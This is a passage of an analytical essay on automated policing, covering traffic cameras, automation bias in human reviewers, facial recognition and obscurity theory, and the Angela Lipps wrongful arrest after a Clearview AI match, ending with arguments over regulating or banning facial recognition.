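Hartzog and colleagues concede that police discretion has "acknowledged problems" and that anyone who applies their theory should consider the advantages of removing it "in certain areas or in certain ways". They do not name the areas. Traffic stops are the obvious candidate, and Modesto shows that a city can replace some of them without giving up human judgment. Silva reviewed cases on his computer and could drop them, but he had no driver to question or car to search. Iowa City's rule is worse in this respect because it requires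 an officer to confront the driver every time.

A reviewer at a desk may still favour some drivers over others, and Silva could see the drivers' faces. Where the registered owner is liable, as in Iowa, the reviewer needs to see only the light, the stop line and the plate, so the city could hide the driver's face. But some owners would have to pay for, or contest, a violation that somebody else committed.

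Cameras can burden Black drivers too. Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers (2024) argue in *Automated Stategraft* that unevenly distributed cameras can lead to biased enforcement, and that the resulting fines do the most harm to people with little money. Their example is Rodney Perry, a young Chicago entrepreneur who received eleven tickets within a year for driving slightly over new, stricter speed limits. He owed more than $700, his car was clamped, and he borrowed money to pay.

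This is a good reason to doubt that automation is neutral, but it doesn't show that officers would be fairer. To find out, researchers would need to compare the drivers whom cameras ticket with those whom officers stop on the same roads, and both groups with everyone who drives there. A camera in a Black neighbourhood also tickets white drivers who speed past it, whereas an officer may let them go. Perry's experience shows how badly a series of small fines can hurt someone, but the fines would have hurt as much if an officer had written the tickets.

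Human review does little about bias in where cameras are placed. A reviewer sees only cases from places where the city has installed cameras, and all eleven of Perry's tickets may have been accurate. The conservation principle mostly puts people after the automated stage, when this bias has already entered. Someone has to deal with it earlier, when the city decides where to put the cameras, how much speeding to ignore and how large to make the fines. Iowa's permit system at least makes cities defend their choice of locations, although the state judges them on road safety, not racial fairness.

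### Reviewers who trust the machine

A reviewer is useful only if they sometimes disagree with the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when there is reason to doubt it, makes disagreement less likely. Hartzog and colleagues quote the law professor Danielle Citron, who reports studies in which people relied on automated decisions even when they suspected a malfunction. Hartzog and colleagues call for safeguards against this bias, but their main safeguard is a human reviewer, who is likely to have it.

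Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, explains the problem using Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automated systems and their operators. Designers automate the easy tasks and leave people to watch for rare failures, which is hard even for a motivated person. After a long run of correct answers, operators pay less attention to what the system is doing, and their skills decline. Operators need more training as the machine becomes more reliable. Jones argues that lawmakers who respond to a problem with automation by simply adding or removing a person can weaken protection for the values they meant to safeguard.

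On this account, Silva may have reviewed carefully partly because the system gave him eight bad cases a morning, which constantly reminded him that it could be wrong. If better cameras reduced the bad cases to 1%, he would see one every two or three mornings, among about a hundred good ones. Experience also matters, because a successor who had only ever approved photographs might judge close cases less well than Silva, who had been a police officer for decades. Joh warns of this loss of skill across policing as machines take over more of the work.

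Having an officer at the scene doesn't solve the problem either, because the officer can still fail to compare the car with the alert. Savicevic and Miner describe several stops in which officers acted on a false alert from a plate reader. In California, a reader mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's plate, and officers held her at gunpoint and made her kneel for 20 minutes before they realised the mistake. In Colorado, the system confused Brittney Gilliam's SUV with a motorcycle that had Montana plates. Officers pulled Gilliam and four children out of the car at gunpoint and made a six-year-old girl lie on the ground, although they could see that the vehicle was not a motorcycle. These are a few of the worst cases, and they don't show how often officers catch a false alert before they act on it.

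Silva's rejections are some evidence to the contrary, since he clearly did not approve everything Redflex sent him. But they can't show how many bad cases he missed, because a rejection rate counts only the errors a reviewer finds. A police department could estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by adding known bad cases to the queue. If a reviewer approved five of 20 planted cases, roughly a quarter of similar real errors might also be getting through. The department could also ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the software's.

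Jones offers one encouraging example of people and computers working together. In a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of the two, a pair of American amateurs with computers beat the supercomputer Hydra and several teams of grandmasters. The amateurs were weaker players but much better at using their machines. The example is dated because chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess players also learn of their mistakes by losing, while an officer who approves a bad ticket may never hear about it if the driver pays. The department should at least tell its reviewers which of their tickets were later overturned on appeal.

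## Facial recognition and Hartzog's privacy writing

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with a database of photos and suggests who the person might be. It extends automated surveillance from cars, which carry number plates, to anyone who walks past a camera. Hartzog and colleagues use the example of Seattle, where officials were debating in early 2014 whether to spend $1.6 million of federal grant money on a citywide surveillance system. Its software would try to match people in camera footage with about 350,000 people whom law enforcement in King County, which includes Seattle, had already photographed. People still screened the images from such systems, but the authors thought full automation might not be far off.

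An officer who spent five seconds on each photograph would need about 486 hours, or twelve working weeks, to compare one face with all 350,000. A police force might do that to find a murderer, but would be unlikely to do it to find a shoplifter or identify everyone at a demonstration. Software makes the comparison almost instantly, so the force no longer has to choose whom to look for.

Hartzog and colleagues expected people to respond with masks and other countermeasures, and thought the law should allow masks in some settings to protect free expression. They cited the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who asked whether a government may ban anonymity to catch masked bank robbers at the expense of masked protesters. A mask can hide a face from a street camera, but not in photographs already online.

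### Cost as a protection of privacy

Hartzog and colleagues draw on two law professors for the idea that practical difficulty protects privacy. Harry Surden, who moderated the 2013 conference session on the speeding experiment, had argued in 2007 that society relies on such difficulty to prevent unwanted conduct, much as it relies on law. His example is the effort of gathering and analysing large amounts of information, which has long kept people anonymous. Paul Ohm proposed making information "hard but possible" to obtain, so that the public could still get it when it mattered. Hartzog and colleagues suggest that artificial difficulty of this sort could also protect people from many other harms of automation.

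Hartzog developed a similar idea he called obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or understand. In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), he and Fred Stutzman argued that online information is easy to discover and understand when a search engine can find it, no password or privacy setting blocks access, it identifies the person, and its meaning is clear to an outsider. Information that lacks one or more of these is to some degree obscure. For example, if a woman's holiday photograph is on a public page without her name, a stranger who has only seen her face in the street has no practical way to find it. Facial recognition makes it possible to search for the photograph using her face.

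This answers the common objection that people who post their pictures publicly have no privacy left to lose. They gave up secrecy, but they could still reasonably expect very few strangers to look at the pictures. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger applied the idea to government surveillance and adopted Ohm's phrase about making things hard but possible.

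Obscurity works in the same way as the inefficiency discussed in the joint article. When a search takes time and money, the police carry out few searches, and automation removes that limit. This link is inferred from the reasoning, however. Apart from the group's joint papers, the article's footnotes cite only one work by Hartzog, a 2005 piece on copyright.

The time and money a search takes are a crude protection. They shield a thief as well as a protester, and they don't stop anyone who has enough of both, such as a determined stalker. A warrant requirement at least makes the police give a judge a reason for a search. If time and money are the only limits, the police can run any search they want badly enough.

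### From design rules to a ban

In his book *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018), Hartzog argued that a technology's design makes some actions easier and others harder, and that lawmakers should therefore regulate design as well as the later use of data. The conservation principle fits this approach because, under it, designers who speed up one stage of enforcement should keep another slow.

Hartzog soon decided that friction was not enough for facial recognition. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), he and Selinger called for a ban. People can't easily hide or change their faces, and governments and social networks already hold huge collections of faces with names attached. Cameras are also everywhere, so there is little to stop anyone from being identified at any time.

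The joint article stops well short of this. Hartzog and colleagues deny that automated technologies are inherently problematic and want to balance them with human involvement. But they warn that automated systems become entrenched and hard to modify once a government adopts them, and conclude that designers should build in enough inefficiency from the start. Someone who doubted that a police force would keep those safeguards for long could conclude from the same warning that the force should never adopt the system.

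Hartzog's more recent work turns from the people under surveillance to the people who make decisions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, released in late 2025 for publication in 2026, he and the law professor Jessica Silbey argue that AI systems undermine institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the press by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decision-making and isolating people from one another. The argument resembles the joint article's case for keeping officials involved, but it is more pessimistic because it implies that officials who rely on AI may gradually lose the judgment that justifies involving them.

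Obscurity limits whom the police find, while discretion governs what officials do with people once they are found. The driver who speeds to the hospital needs discretion, because the camera correctly recorded a violation. Obscurity better serves a protester in a crowd, since an official who knows the protester's name may use discretion vindictively. Obscurity might also keep an innocent person who resembles a culprit from coming to police attention, but once that person is a suspect, somebody has to check the facts, because there is no violation to excuse.

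### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a service with billions of pictures taken from the internet. They passed the result to Fargo's police, according to Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*. The result pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

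A Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. He wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, and hair style and colour, according to the police file cited in InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026). The police chief, Dave Zibolski, told CNN that investigators had also taken steps independent of AI, but it remains unclear what other evidence linked her to the crimes. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota.

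Prosecutors and a judge also reviewed the case before her arrest. According to a police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), the State's Attorney's Office, the local prosecutors, had the file from 2 June to 1 July. On 1 July, the prosecutors issued charges, and a judge reviewed the case, signed a warrant and authorised extradition. Zibolski later cited both reviews to defend the department. The prosecutors and the judge were deciding whether there was probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of guilt, and they did not find the mistake.

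US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers from North Dakota collected her, and Fargo police did not interview her until 19 December. By then her lawyer had her bank records, which showed her depositing Social Security cheques and buying cigarettes and pizza in Tennessee at around the time of the thefts. On 23 December the detective, the prosecutors and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. The dismissal lets prosecutors refile the charges, and Fargo police have said this may happen if further investigation supports it.

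The match explains only part of her detention. According to her own complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she spent several months in Tennessee while the authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences. Zibolski says his department learned only on 5 December that she was in custody, but her lawyers have seen an email telling various North Dakota officers about her arrest the day it happened. Lipps lost her home and her car, and in September 2026 she sued the city and the detective for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

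### What the human checks could not catch

Only the search for a face was automatic. A detective, a prosecutor and a judge made every decision between the match and the warrant, so the process had plenty of the human involvement that the conservation principle is meant to preserve. It was also slow, but Lipps bore almost all of the delay. Hartzog and colleagues wrote that a traffic camera failure would annoy an innocent person without being catastrophic, but that reassurance does not apply to an arrest warrant.

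The detective's check was weak because it repeated the software's comparison. A program that searches billions of photographs for a similar face will tend to return someone who looks similar, so a person who compares the two faces will often agree with it. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, it would produce about one false match for every three searches of Seattle's 350,000 people, and about a thousand for every search of a billion people. A resemblance proves less as the database grows, so the police have more need of other kinds of evidence, such as bank records or a phone's location.

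A more accurate program might not have saved Lipps either. West Fargo had searched using the photograph from a fake ID, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that it had also submitted the surveillance pictures of the woman at the bank. Zibolski explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the face on a fake ID may not belong to the person using it. Even a perfect match would have identified only the person in the photograph. In her complaint, Lipps says that she and the woman in the footage differed in build, facial features and tattoos.

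This complicates Vagle's argument in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, a law review essay that opens with the Lipps case. Vagle argues that AI tools help police avoid accountability because nobody outside the company knows how the tools reach their results, and because officers defer to them instead of using their own judgment. The second point fits the case well. But Fargo's detectives could have avoided their main mistake by asking which picture West Fargo had searched, which required no knowledge of Clearview's algorithm.

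It did become hard to establish who was accountable. Zibolski pointed to the prosecutor and the judge, while West Fargo's police noted that they had not sent prosecutors any charges against Lipps. A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) quotes a Clearview spokeswoman as saying that the product generates leads and does not make identifications.

West Fargo's conduct is some evidence in favour of human judgment. Its detectives had the same match as Fargo's detective but decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own fraud case. In Fargo, the lead ended in an arrest. Fargo's detective may have had other material from the Fargo banks, so the two decisions aren't fully comparable, but the different outcomes suggest that a great deal depended on the standard of proof the officers set for themselves.

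### Regulated use or a ban

Supporters of regulated use argue that failures like this are failures of police work. Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant, after software flagged her as a possible match to a carjacking suspect. In Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023), the city's police chief attributed the arrest to lapses in the investigation. If he was right, the remedy is to make officers investigate properly, and a ban would lose useful leads.

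Fargo has since tried to do this. Its police department's policy *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which took effect in March, allows officers to search for a suspect only in felonies and serious misdemeanours, and only after other means of identification have failed. A supervisor must approve each request, and officers should submit every available image of the incident. They may use only approved state, regional and federal centres, not other police departments or private services. A match is a lead and can't by itself justify an arrest. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports it.

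These rules would probably have spared Lipps. They prohibit using another department's search, and they would have required Fargo to send the surveillance pictures to the state centre. When Fargo finally sent them in March 2026, the centre returned other potential suspects.

But the policy still allows the mistake made in the original investigation. Its examples of other ways to confirm an identity include interviews, phone data and bank records, but also a review of social media accounts, which the detective had already done. A careless supervisor could accept another look at the suspect's photographs as independent evidence. The commander of the detectives' division also carries out the audits, so the department is largely checking itself. A stricter rule would require evidence that doesn't depend on appearance and have someone outside the division review the cases.

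Nate Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, doubts that rules are enough. He told A&E Crime + Investigation that a false match is dangerous because it picks out someone who resembles the suspect, and automation bias then helps it taint the rest of the investigation. He wants a lasting national ban, or safeguards where a ban is politically impossible. Wessler counts 14 known wrongful arrests and believes the true number is far higher, because police often don't tell judges or defence lawyers that they used the software. Without the number of searches, no one can work out from this count how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. The benefits are also unclear. Ian Adams, a criminologist whom Sottile interviewed, says police are adopting new technologies with little evidence that they work.

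Hartzog and Selinger argue that limited rules would still let facial recognition spread, because each permitted use gives governments a reason to add cameras and databases and gives the public time to get used to them. This objection to regulated use doesn't depend on the technology making errors. Events in Fargo offer some support for the argument. Zibolski said his department's leaders had not known that West Fargo had bought its own system, and they prohibited its use only after an innocent woman had spent months in jail.

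Better software and stricter police work would weaken Wessler's objection but strengthen Hartzog's. If every match were correct and every arrest justified, a government could still identify everyone at a protest or outside a clinic. A rule about what officers do after a match would not protect those people, since the police would already have their names. The Lipps case is therefore strong evidence for requiring independent proof before an arrest, but it provides little evidence about whether a ban is necessary.

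A narrower ban could preserve much of the obscurity that Hartzog wants to protect. A legislature could forbid police to scan crowds or search pictures taken from the internet, but let them compare a suspect's photograph with local booking photographs. Under that law, a Fargo detective could not easily have come across a woman in Tennessee. The police would lose some leads, including a few that might identify a trafficked child, and the legislature might have to make an exception for such victims. Hartzog and Selinger would probably object that exceptions tend to grow. That fear is reasonable, but legislators can also weaken a complete ban, as Iowa City's council did with its restrictions on traffic cameras.
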